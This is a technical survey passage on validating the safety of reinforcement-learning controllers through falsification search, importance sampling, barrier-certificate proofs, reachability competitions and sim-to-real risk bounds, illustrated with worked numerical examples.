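*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) searches for failures with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters promising candidates over several generations. The method, STARLA, starts from 1,500 ordinary rollouts and favours those with a low return, a high predicted probability of failure, or a policy that scored its top two actions almost equally. It joins the start of one rollout to the end of another at a point where the policy scores the available actions almost identically in both. It also makes small changes to single states and runs the policy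 from there. After up to ten generations, the testers rerun the resulting rollouts in the simulator to check that they fail.

The researchers tested STARLA on two standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and fails if it leaves its track. In their version of Mountain Car, a weak car has to climb one hill and fails if it goes over the other.

| | Test rollouts | Failures found by STARLA | Failures found at random |
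|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |

These averages show a real advantage, but random testing already found failures in 33 percent of Cart-Pole rollouts and 13 percent of Mountain Car rollouts. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a policy that fails once in 10,000 rollouts. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that failures were common and explain that the standard rewards do little to discourage them.

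STARLA finds examples of failures but does not estimate the probability of failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues also extracted rules that describe the failures, such as a cart near the right end of the track with the pole leaning to the right. For Cart-Pole, the rules had a median precision of about 99 percent, meaning that about 99 percent of the rollouts they flagged were failures. But half of the rollouts in that test were failures. If a policy failed once in 10,000 rollouts and the rules had the same error rates, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged rollouts would be failures. The researchers say that the rules are not sufficient to evaluate the risk of deployment.

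*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds dangerous starting points in another way. It first uses a search algorithm to solve the task, which was the video game Super Mario Bros. It then tests the policy in the states where the algorithm had to backtrack, which it treats as safety-critical.

### Searching where a model checker finds nothing

A *model checker* is a program that tests whether a simplified model of a system meets a stated requirement. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model by grouping similar states from recorded rollouts. If the checker finds no violation, a search starts from the states that look riskiest and alters them to reach conditions the recordings cover poorly.

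With a budget of 100 rollouts, the search reported 94 violations in a maze task and 86 in a navigation task. The model checker found between 5 and 11 in each task. However, the search counts a violation when a neural network's estimate of future risk passes a threshold, so the violations it reports are predicted failures rather than observed collisions. The search also alters states directly, and the policy may never reach some of the altered states.

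The number of violations a search finds is a poor measure of its value, because a few new problems are more useful to engineers than a hundred versions of a known one. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, an earlier method called DRLFuzz reported 100 violations, more than the new search did, but they were much closer to the recorded data. Their average distance from it was 5.8, compared with more than 49 for the new search.

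Le and colleagues then added a *shield*, which switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is too high. With the shield, the model checker found no violations in either task, but the search still reported 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task, so the checker's result did not rule out violations.

Le and colleagues also present a theorem that the probability of missing a violation is at most δ. It assumes that the simplified model contains every unsafe path or flags the path's starting point, that the risk estimates are accurate everywhere, and that the search recognises unfamiliar states with probability at least 1 − δ. Most of the conclusion follows directly from these assumptions, and the proof doesn't account for the limited number of rollouts. In practice, the method finds counterexamples but doesn't estimate a failure rate.

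### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure probability by plain sampling, engineers divide the number of failures by the number of rollouts, n. The standard error of this estimate, relative to p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small.

For p = 0.0001, a relative error of 10 percent requires np = 100. That takes a million rollouts, about 100 of which fail.

*Importance sampling* can reduce this number. It draws conditions from a *proposal distribution* Q that makes failures more common, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If D is the operating distribution and cᵢ is 1 when rollout i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

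p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(ζᵢ)cᵢ, with w(ζ) = D(ζ)/Q(ζ).

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over repeated experiments, as long as Q can produce every condition under which the robot might fail in service.

Suppose the robot falls only on oily ramps, which occur in one rollout in 1,000, and that it falls on 10 percent of them, so its failure probability is 0.0001. If the engineers put half of their rollouts on oily ramps, each fall gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. They then need only 1,900 rollouts, with about 95 falls, to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10 percent.

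### When the proposal misses a failure mode

Now suppose that falls have two causes, oily ramps and trailing cables. Each occurs in one rollout in 1,000 and makes the robot fall 5 percent of the time. The failure probability is still 0.0001, but the engineers know only about the ramps. They run 4,000 rollouts, half on oily ramps and half under all other conditions in their usual proportions.

About 100 rollouts end in a fall on a ramp, which gives an estimated risk of falling of 0.00005, with a relative standard error of about 10 percent. Cables appear in only about two of the 4,000 rollouts, so there is a 90 percent chance that the robot never falls over one. In that case the engineers report half the true risk, and the standard error they calculate does not reflect the missing falls over cables.

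If the robot does fall over a cable, the fall has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 0.00055, more than five times the true risk. The estimate is right on average over many such experiments but wrong in almost any single one. If the proposal leaves out cables entirely, the estimate approaches half the true risk, however many rollouts the engineers run.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

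A good proposal distribution requires some idea of where the policy fails, which is hard to learn when the policy almost never fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, learned from earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often. They trained a neural network on data saved during the policy's training to predict f(ζ), the probability of failure from starting conditions ζ.

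To find a failure, their method draws thousands of starting conditions, which costs almost nothing, and runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, it draws conditions from

Q(ζ) ∝ √f(ζ) × D(ζ).

Weighting each condition's usual frequency by the square root of f gives the smallest error if f is the exact probability of failure and chance partly determines the outcome of each rollout. Relative to their usual frequency, conditions with a 1 percent chance of failure are then sampled a tenth as often as conditions that always cause failure.

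Uesato and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The upper rows of the table give the median of five policies for each task. The lower rows give the number of rollouts needed for a 95 percent chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true value.

| | Random testing | Guided by predicted risk |
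|---|---|---|
| Car: average rollouts to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: average rollouts to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car: rollouts to estimate the risk | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: rollouts to estimate the risk | 510,000 | 15,000 |

If the humanoid falls in one of every 110,000 rollouts on average, random testing needs about 330,000 rollouts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 rollouts, so a team that used as many rollouts for testing as for training could have seen no falls.

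The method yields both counterexamples and a failure probability. Uesato and colleagues checked the probability unusually thoroughly, using 20 million random rollouts to measure the humanoid's true failure rate and 5 million to measure the car's. Without that check, they could not have known that the proposal covered all the important failures. A team with a slow simulator won't be able to run that many rollouts, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the estimate will often be too low if the network underestimates the risk of failure in some conditions. The method also depends on the final policy failing in ways that resemble the failures of earlier versions.

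The estimates were useful for choosing between policies despite their large error. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36, while the guided method picked one that was more than three times as reliable. The final version was not the most reliable, so a team can't just deploy it by default.

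### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

Crashes usually depend on what other road users do over several seconds, so a proposal distribution for road traffic has to cover whole sequences of manoeuvres. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that adding occasional hostile manoeuvres to otherwise natural traffic could greatly reduce the required test distance without biasing the estimate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to decide when another car should make such a manoeuvre.

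A test's weight is the product, over all time steps, of each manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. If a car's natural probability of cutting in is 0.001 and the network raises it to 0.1, a crash that follows counts as a hundredth of a crash. The network leaves the natural probabilities unchanged in most time steps, so those steps contribute a factor of 1, which helps keep the weights from becoming extremely large or small.

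Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train this kind of network because so few moments in traffic matter for safety. The researchers' *dense* version discards the moments that don't. In one experiment, where the network controlled the eight nearest cars and got a reward of 20 for every crash, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. Only the dense version learned to cause crashes. That experiment produced only examples of crashes, while the weighted tests also produce a crash rate.

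In simulated tests on 400 metres of two-lane highway, the crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test in natural traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ in the hostile environment before weighting. Estimating the natural rate to within 30 percent took an average of 91,000 hostile tests, compared with 190 million natural ones. The weighted rate matched the natural rate within the precision of the experiment, but 234 million natural tests at this rate produce only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal whether the method had missed a tenth of the risk.

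One variant missed some failures. It collected its training data with the same policy it was training, and its weighted estimate was too low, even though its raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress. The final method avoids this by collecting data with a separate, fixed policy.

The researchers also drove a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same 30 percent precision after about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with the more than 20 million that natural traffic would have required on each. These results are valid only if the traffic model is accurate, because every natural probability in the weights comes from that model. Feng and colleagues varied mainly the surrounding vehicles and the road layout, so the estimated risk does not account for weather, for example.

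Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select test cases from recorded driving to represent ordinary conditions and cover rare, high-risk ones. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning and scenario search as evidence that learning-based methods can expose failures. DEPLOY-RL corrects for the bias of its boundary search by calibrating on other policies instead of weighting each rollout.

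### A search that finds nothing

Finding one genuine counterexample proves that the policy can fail, but if a search finds none, a different or longer search still might. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, accepts that no testing method is guaranteed to find every safety violation, and therefore adds a monitor intended to predict violations while the policy is running.

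Importance sampling can be especially misleading here. If no rollout fails, the estimate is zero and so is its calculated standard error. Engineers can still get a valid limit if they know how far the proposal undersamples any condition. Suppose that no condition is more than W times as common in service as in the proposal. Then p is at most W times the failure probability under Q, and after n rollouts without a failure the 95 percent limit is about

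3W/n.

In the example with ramps and cables, W is about 2, so 4,000 rollouts without a fall would support a limit of 0.15 percent. A proposal that leaves out some conditions has no finite W, so it can't support a limit. Most falsification searches keep changing where they look and don't track these probabilities, so a limit can't be calculated when they find no failures.

A team can test its search on policies known to fail, such as early versions from training. If the search finds a failure in each of 59 such policies, the zero-failure bound limits its miss rate to 5 percent for policies of that kind. The final policy probably fails less often and less obviously, so the search's miss rate could be much higher for it.

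### Retraining on the failures

Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest training the policy on the counterexamples. There is some evidence that training on difficult cases helps. Uesato and colleagues trained their car on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which cut its failure probability roughly 20-fold.

The same experiment shows why the old failures can't serve as the final test. When the researchers put the car back on the tracks where it had crashed during training, excluding those too extreme for the test distribution, it didn't crash on any of them. In random testing, the median policy still crashed about once in 1,000 rollouts. Engineers should rerun old failures after every change, because a repeated failure means the repair didn't work, but success on them is only weak evidence of how the controller will perform in other conditions.

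To keep the final validation unbiased, the team should finish searching and retraining, freeze the policy, and only then draw new rollouts from the operating distribution. These rollouts can include oily ramps, even though the policy has trained on them, as long as they appear as often as they do in service. If the test cases come from a limited set of recordings, the team has to set some aside for validation before the search begins.

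If the robot fails the final validation, the retrained policy must be tested on a new sample of rollouts. To keep the overall chance of false approval at 5 percent, the team can allow 2.5 percent for the first attempt, 1.25 percent for the second, and so on, halving each time. Supporting a limit of 0.1 percent on the probability of a fall then takes about 3,690 rollouts without a fall on the first attempt and 4,380 on the second. A team that allows itself only one attempt needs about 2,995.

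## Mathematical proofs of safety from a model of the system

Engineers write equations for how the robot moves, add the frozen policy, and prove that no trajectory the equations allow ends in a malfunction, or that the probability of one stays below a stated limit. The proof covers every state in the model, including states that the validation rollouts missed, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out.

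### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Engineers cannot check infinitely many trajectories one by one, so they look for a *certificate function*, a function of the state whose values prove the claim for all trajectories. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) gives the conditions for two common kinds of certificate function in systems without random disturbances.

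A *Lyapunov function* V proves stability, meaning that the system settles towards a set of goal states. Like height above the bottom of a bowl, V is zero at the goal states, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory until the system reaches them.

A stable robot regains its posture after a push, but it might hit a wall while doing so. To prove safety, engineers use a *barrier function* B, which must meet three conditions:

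1. B ≥ 0 in every starting state.
2. B < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. dB/dt + B ≥ 0 wherever B ≥ 0, where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the system moves.

The third condition lets B fall, but more slowly as it nears zero. If B starts at a positive value B(0), it stays at or above B(0)e^(−t), which is always positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The safety filter that Trakas and colleagues tested uses a step-by-step version of this condition.

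Suppose the inspection robot is d metres from a wall, and its policy drives it forward at 0.5d metres a second. With B = d, the third condition holds, because −0.5d + d is never negative. If the policy drives at 2d metres a second, the sum is −d and the condition fails. But this robot also slows down as it approaches and never touches the wall, so a controller can be safe even when this certificate doesn't prove it.

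### Random disturbances

If disturbances follow a bell curve, an arbitrarily large push is always possible, so no proof can rule out failure completely. It can limit the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) sets out the conditions. The signs are reversed here, so B is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones:

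- B ≥ 0 everywhere.
- B ≤ η in every starting state.
- B ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state x, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x)/α + β, with α at least 1.

The probability of a failure within N steps is then at most η + βN.

This follows from tracking the average of B over runs that each stop as soon as they fail. That average starts at η or less and rises by at most β per step, so after N steps it is at most η + βN. Since B is at least 1 in every failed run and never negative in the others, the share of failed runs can't exceed the average. When β is zero, B is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The gambler's capital in the e-value test is also a supermartingale.

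For instance, let x be the robot's distance in metres from the middle of its path. At each step the policy halves the deviation and a random disturbance w, with mean zero and variance 0.01, adds to it:

x′ = 0.5x + w.

The robot starts at x = 0.1, and |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe. Try B = x². At the start B is 0.01, so η = 0.01, and in unsafe states B is at least 1. The expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.01, which is at most x² + 0.01, so β = 0.01. Over ten steps, the failure probability is at most

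0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11.

If the variance is 0.04 instead, β becomes 0.04 and the bound for the same controller rises to 0.41. An engineer who underestimated the disturbances would report 0.11 even if the proof contained no mistakes.

Both bounds are far above the true failure probabilities if w follows a bell curve. Those probabilities are below one in 10¹⁶ for the smaller variance and about one in 8,000 for the larger. The proof with x² uses only the variance, so its bounds must hold for every distribution with that variance, including ones with rare, very large disturbances. Choosing B = x⁴ and assuming a bell curve lowers the bounds to 0.4 and 5.8 percent. But that assumption has to hold for the largest disturbances, which are the hardest to measure.

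The bound also grows with time. With β = 0.01, it reaches 100 percent after 99 steps, or about two seconds at fifty decisions a second. To keep it below 1 percent for a rollout of 1,000 steps, β must be less than one in 100,000. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) presents a simpler way to calculate finite-time bounds and reports that they are tighter in practice than those of an earlier method. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) adds conditions that give both upper and lower bounds on the probability of safety. If these are far apart, a high bound on the probability of failure may be due to a loose proof rather than a bad controller.

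Supermartingales can prove stability too. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) uses a function whose expected value drops by at least ε per step until the system reaches its target. If the function starts at V, the expected number of steps to the target is at most V/ε. For example, if the function starts at 5 and drops by at least 0.1 per step in expectation, the system reaches its target in at most 50 steps on average.

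### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* calculates a region that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. It usually requires a firm limit on the disturbances. Suppose w in the example can't exceed 0.3 in either direction. If the deviation is at most r now, it is at most 0.5r + 0.3 after the next step. Starting from 0.1, the limits are 0.35, 0.475, 0.54 and so on towards 0.6, so the robot never reaches 1. If w can be as large as 0.6, the third limit is 1.06, and three disturbances of that size in the same direction would take the robot off its path.

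If the controller is a neural network, the software also has to find every action the network could output anywhere in the region. Computing this set exactly can take far too long, so the software uses a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain it. This makes the calculated region too large at each step, and the excess carries over into the next. The calculated region can therefore overlap the unsafe states even when no real trajectory reaches them. Splitting the starting region into smaller boxes reduces the excess, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 10,000 boxes for four variables and a trillion for twelve.

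### The size of system within reach

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification software, has a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 tasks. The table gives the results for four of the harder tasks, one of which has two controllers.

| Task | State variables | Control steps | Tools that proved it for all starting states |
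|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches and holds an altitude | 12 | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Robot avoids an obstacle (ordinary training) | 4 | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Robot avoids an obstacle (robust training) | 4 | 30 | All four |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 | None |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 500 | None |

The quadrotor result is impressive for a system with 12 state variables. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after its developers narrowed the starting ranges of six variables by a factor of 100 each.

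The docking controller, trained with reinforcement learning, has been harder to verify. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the region CORA calculated grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The margin is also thin. In the worst corner of the starting region, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so even a slight overestimate can make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

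The cart's task is simple, but its controller makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, and the bounds loosen with each one. CORA proved the result only when each starting range was cut to 40 percent of its original width, which left less than 3 percent of the original region by volume. Controllers for walking robots make decisions at least as often.

The training method can make a controller's safety easier to prove. The two obstacle-avoidance controllers had the same architecture, but the developers trained one on sets of possible states and the other on single points. CORA took 2 seconds to verify the controller trained on sets and 412 seconds to verify the one trained on points.

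None of the networks in the competition had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The quadrotor's network has roughly 9,000 parameters, whereas a walking policy can have millions. None of the 12 tasks involves legs that repeatedly strike the ground. The tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster on several. A complete proof for the inspection robot's walking policy is well beyond what these tools have demonstrated.

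### Learning a certificate and checking it

Finding a certificate function by hand is difficult for a complicated system, so researchers often train a neural network to be one. In the framework that Yu and colleagues describe, training adjusts the policy and the barrier together. The loss has one term for each barrier condition and is positive whenever a sampled state breaks one:

loss = average of max(−B, 0) over starting states
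+ average of max(B, 0) over unsafe states
+ average of max(−dB/dt − B, 0) over states where B ≥ 0.

A loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states, but the proof needs them to hold at every state in between as well. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) therefore adds a check after training that bounds the network's output over whole regions. If the check fails in a region, engineers can split that region to get tighter bounds, or train further on states from it. The certificate becomes a proof only when the check succeeds in every region.

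This check requires equations for the system. Yu and colleagues studied the case where engineers have only a simulator. Their method records the states in simulated runs that violate a barrier condition or the safety requirement, and retrains on them. One version also estimates how soon a violation could occur. In the examples they show, it predicted a violation of the barrier condition before it predicted a collision.

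They tested the method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The figures below are shares of time, averaged over 50 runs.

| | Before repair | Retrained on unsafe states only | Retrained on broken barrier conditions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone outside unsafe states | 93.99% | 96.61% | 99.13% |
| B ≥ 0 | 87.03% | – | 100.00% |
| Third barrier condition holds | 45.38% | – | 90.66% |

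The barrier helped produce a safer policy, but it does not prove that the policy is safe. After the repair, B was never negative even though the drone spent 0.87 percent of the time in unsafe states, so the barrier must have rated some unsafe states as safe. The third condition also failed about 9 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues state that the repaired policies carry no guarantee and could in principle be worse than the originals, though they never saw this happen.

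A share of time also doesn't give the probability that a run will fail. If each of the 50 runs lasted two minutes, like the runs used for the repair, 0.87 percent of the total time would be about 52 seconds. The drone could have spent all of them in a single run, or about one second in every run.

In a second task, a ship sailed among 32 others under a policy that was already safe almost all the time. The researchers kept the policy fixed and retrained only the barrier, which reduced the number of broken conditions. Unlike the drone's repair, this one does not change the controller, so earlier validation results remain valid.

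### Proofs that allow for faulty actuators

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a failure probability for a controller whose commands sometimes go wrong. Their method, MOSAIC, needs the policy, equations for the system, and a *fault model* that gives the probability of each fault. It then works as follows:

1. Divide the starting states into boxes.
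2. Split each box until the network provably chooses the same action throughout each piece.
3. Calculate a box that contains every possible next state, once for normal execution and once for each fault.
4. Repeat for the required number of steps, then find the highest probability of reaching a failure from each starting box.
5. Split the boxes with high probabilities and calculate again.

Suppose the only fault is that a command runs twice, with probability 0.2, and that the robot fails from a certain box only if the next two commands both run twice. The failure probability for that box is then 0.2² = 0.04. If the real fault probability is 0.3, the failure probability is 0.09.

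Bacci and Parker applied the method with this fault to a pendulum and to a cart balancing a pole. Their proofs covered seven time steps and took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. They showed that some starting regions had no risk of failure within that time, even with the fault. But seven steps last only 0.14 seconds at fifty decisions a second, and the pendulum alone required up to 225,000 boxes. The proofs do limit the failure probability, but over a period too short for most deployment decisions.

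### Barriers estimated from rollouts

Some barriers hold only with statistical confidence. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, run a policy 1,000 times and fit two barriers to the results, one giving a cautious estimate of the safe region and the other a generous one. The method requires no equations for the system. A neural network first compresses each camera image into a few numbers, and each barrier is a linear function of those numbers.

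For a barrier with m parameters and k violations in N rollouts, they calculate the limit

ε = [k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ))] / N.

They then retrain the policy from starting points that tend to lead into the area between the two barriers, where its safety is uncertain, and calculate new limits. The results for two simulated tasks with δ = 0.001 were as follows.

| | Before retraining | After retraining | After the same amount of ordinary training |
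|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |
| Cart and pole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |

The retraining narrowed the ranges considerably, and the barriers show where the policy is likely to fail as well as how often. The lower figures are doubtful, though, because both ends of each range come from the same formula, which with 11 parameters gives 2.2 percent even when there are no violations. A policy that never fails would also get 2.2 percent, so that figure can't be a minimum for the failure probability. The upper figures are also high. Counting failures in 1,000 rollouts would give a limit of 18 percent at this confidence only if about 140 of them failed.

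Like other sampled evidence, these barriers don't reflect faults that never appeared in the 1,000 rollouts. Prashant and Easwaran also assume that every starting state is safe and that the sampled trajectories are representative of deployment. A full proof would have to show that every starting state is safe, and it wouldn't depend on sampled trajectories being representative.

### When the model is wrong

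Proofs are most useful for rare combinations of conditions. In the earlier example, a robot fell only when it turned on a wet ramp with a heavy load, and 3,000 validation rollouts had a 74 percent chance of missing this. A proof that covers ramps, water and loads must account for this case, however rare it is. But if the model leaves out water, the proof can succeed even though the real robot will fall in those conditions.

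Seemingly minor modelling choices can change the result. In one competition task, tools had to check whether a neural network controller brings a pendulum into a set range within half a second and keeps it there. Three tools proved that it does, assuming the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous updates, under which the same network fails.

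In another task, a system advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. With a starting descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice. The proof for the first case is correct, but it assumes the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration.

Fulton and Platzer accept that formal verification gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". They note that detailed physical models are expensive to build and often too complex to verify, so engineers who make a model more realistic may no longer be able to prove the system safe. They therefore use a monitor that checks the model while the system runs, comparing the observed motion after each action with what the equations predict. For example, if a car accelerates at a rate A for t seconds,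 its speed should rise by At. As long as the observations fit the model, the learned controller may choose only from actions that the proof has shown to be safe.

If the car hits ice and its speed doesn't rise as predicted, the monitor detects the mismatch and the guarantee no longer holds. The controller may then try any action, and the researchers trained it to return the car to conditions that the model describes. In their preliminary experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe states but did not eliminate them. The monitor can react only after the car has moved in a way the model didn't predict, which may be too late on ice. With real sensors, the comparison needs some tolerance for noise, and engineers can set that tolerance sensibly only if they have measured the model's error on hardware.

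## Tests on hardware and controllers in service

Engineers can measure a simulator's error by running one policy on the same task in simulation and on the machine. A team in Würzburg did this with InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that turns by speeding up or slowing down three small flywheels called reaction wheels. In December 2025, a policy trained entirely in simulation turned the satellite to a target direction seven times in a row. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares each turn with a simulation of it.

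All seven turns settled within 1 degree of the target on every axis, both in orbit and in simulation, but settling took 44 to 96 seconds in orbit and 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. The size of the sim-to-real gap therefore depends on what engineers count as a malfunction. Counting only turns that never settle gives no malfunctions in either setting, while counting turns that take longer than a minute to settle gives four in orbit and none in simulation.

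Much of the difference probably came from the wheels. They sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after the satellite switched them on, and they responded poorly at low speeds. Their sensors also reported sudden jumps in speed that hadn't happened. The simulator included none of these faults. The team had used *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's settings between training rollouts so that the policy learns to work in a range of conditions. For example, they varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15 percent. The policy also worked with the faulty wheels, but nobody could have known that it would from the ranges used in training.

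### The risk verification gap

If real trajectories stay close to simulated ones, the real risk can't be much higher than the simulated risk. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, call the difference between the two risks the *risk verification gap* and derive limits on its size.

They give each rollout a safety margin instead of a pass or a fail. Suppose the inspection robot must stay within 1 metre of the middle of its path. Its margin is 1 minus its largest deviation in metres. The cost Z is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive cost means a malfunction. Two measures describe the worst rollouts:

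- The *value-at-risk* (VaR) at level β is the smallest number that Z stays at or below with probability at least β.
- The *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level β is the average of Z over the worst 1 − β of rollouts.

If a robot with a deviation limit of 1 metre strays by up to 0.7 metres in 90 of 100 rollouts, and by 1.1 metres on average in the other ten, the VaR at 90 percent is −0.3 and the CVaR is 0.1. The VaR is negative, so at most 10 percent of rollouts fail, but the CVaR is positive because the worst tenth exceed the limit on average.

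Now suppose that every real trajectory stays within a distance Δ of its simulated twin, which has the same starting state and the same random disturbances. The real margin can then be at most Δ smaller, so

real risk ≤ simulated risk + Δ.

With Δ = 0.2 metres, the robot's real VaR is at most −0.1, so the robot stays within its limit in at least 90 percent of real rollouts. With Δ = 0.4, the upper bound on the VaR rises to +0.1, which no longer guarantees this. Unlike the total variation bound, this bound loosens only a little when the simulator is always slightly wrong, because a small error in joint friction may move the robot by only a few centimetres.

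Δ is difficult to find. One method calculates how fast an error can grow. If each step can multiply the existing error by 1.1 and add 1 centimetre, the limit after 50 steps, or one second of walking, is 11.6 metres. If each step instead shrinks the existing error to 0.9 of its size before adding the centimetre, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. Systems in which existing errors shrink like this are *incrementally input-to-state stable*, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption.

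Another method treats the distance between twins as a random quantity Γ, estimates it from paired runs, and uses

real risk ≤ simulated risk + risk of Γ.

This is tighter than using the largest possible distance, but it requires a risk measure for which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. CVaR has this property, but VaR doesn't. For example, if two independent costs each have an 8 percent chance of being 1 and are otherwise 0, both have a VaR of 0 at the 90 percent level, but their sum is positive in 15 percent of runs and has a VaR of 1. Adding two VaRs at the 90 percent level gives a limit that is guaranteed to hold in at least 80 percent of runs, not 90.

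### A racing car and an underwater vehicle

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that drives around a bend in a hallway. The car steers using 21 distance readings from a lidar, a laser scanner. They trained six policies on ideal lidar readings with a little noise added. They then tested the policies with two other lidar models. One leaves out five readings, as happens when a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface, and the other is a neural network that imitates readings recorded on the real car. Each policy made 50,000 runs with each lidar model. The table gives the VaR at 90 percent and the limit the method predicts for the imitated lidar, based on the runs with missing readings.

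| Policy | Ideal lidar | Missing readings | Imitated real lidar | Predicted limit for imitated lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 | 2.02 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 1.83 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 | 1.57 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 1.59 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.81 |

Every policy looked safe at the 90 percent level with ideal lidar, but each broke the safety condition in at least 8 percent of runs with the imitated lidar. Policy 1 had the lowest risk with ideal lidar, by a small margin, and the highest with imitated lidar, so a team that chose its policy in the original simulator would have chosen the worst one.

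The predicted limits all held, but they were 12 to 21 times the measured values. Two cars can end up far apart because one turned slightly later, even if neither came near a wall. The distance between twins also includes differences in speed and heading, which do not by themselves reduce the margin. The limits were more useful for comparing policies, since the two with the lowest limits also had the lowest measured risk.

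The second test used an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seafloor. If the vehicle leaves a set range of distances from the pipe, it must return within a set time. The researchers trained four policies on a simplified model and tested them in 300 three-minute runs of a detailed physics simulator. Here the simplified model correctly identified the two best policies and the worst. In the detailed simulator, three policies had a VaR between −8.4 and −6.0, but their predicted limits were positive, between 5.2 and 7.3, so a team that relied on the limits would have rejected them. One of the three had a CVaR of 8.8, so its worst tenth of runs broke the requirement by a wide margin on average.

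To get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, Cleaveland and colleagues use a percentile above the 90th, and it rises as the number of runs falls. With 50,000 runs, their formula requires the 91.6th percentile. With 300 runs, it requires the 106th, so it can't give a limit. The VaR figures for the detailed underwater simulator therefore can't be upper limits from that formula, though they may be good estimates. The formula also requires many more runs than the zero-failure bound when failures are rare. To show that the failure probability is at most 0.1 percent, it would need about 19 million runs without a failure, while the zero-failure bound needs 2,995.

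Both of the "real" systems in these experiments were simulators, and Cleaveland and colleagues leave hardware tests for future work. Hardware tests are harder because engineers can replay the same random disturbances in two simulators but not on a physical robot. The researchers also point out that once engineers have enough real trajectories to estimate Γ, they can estimate the real risk directly.

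### Combining simulated and hardware trials

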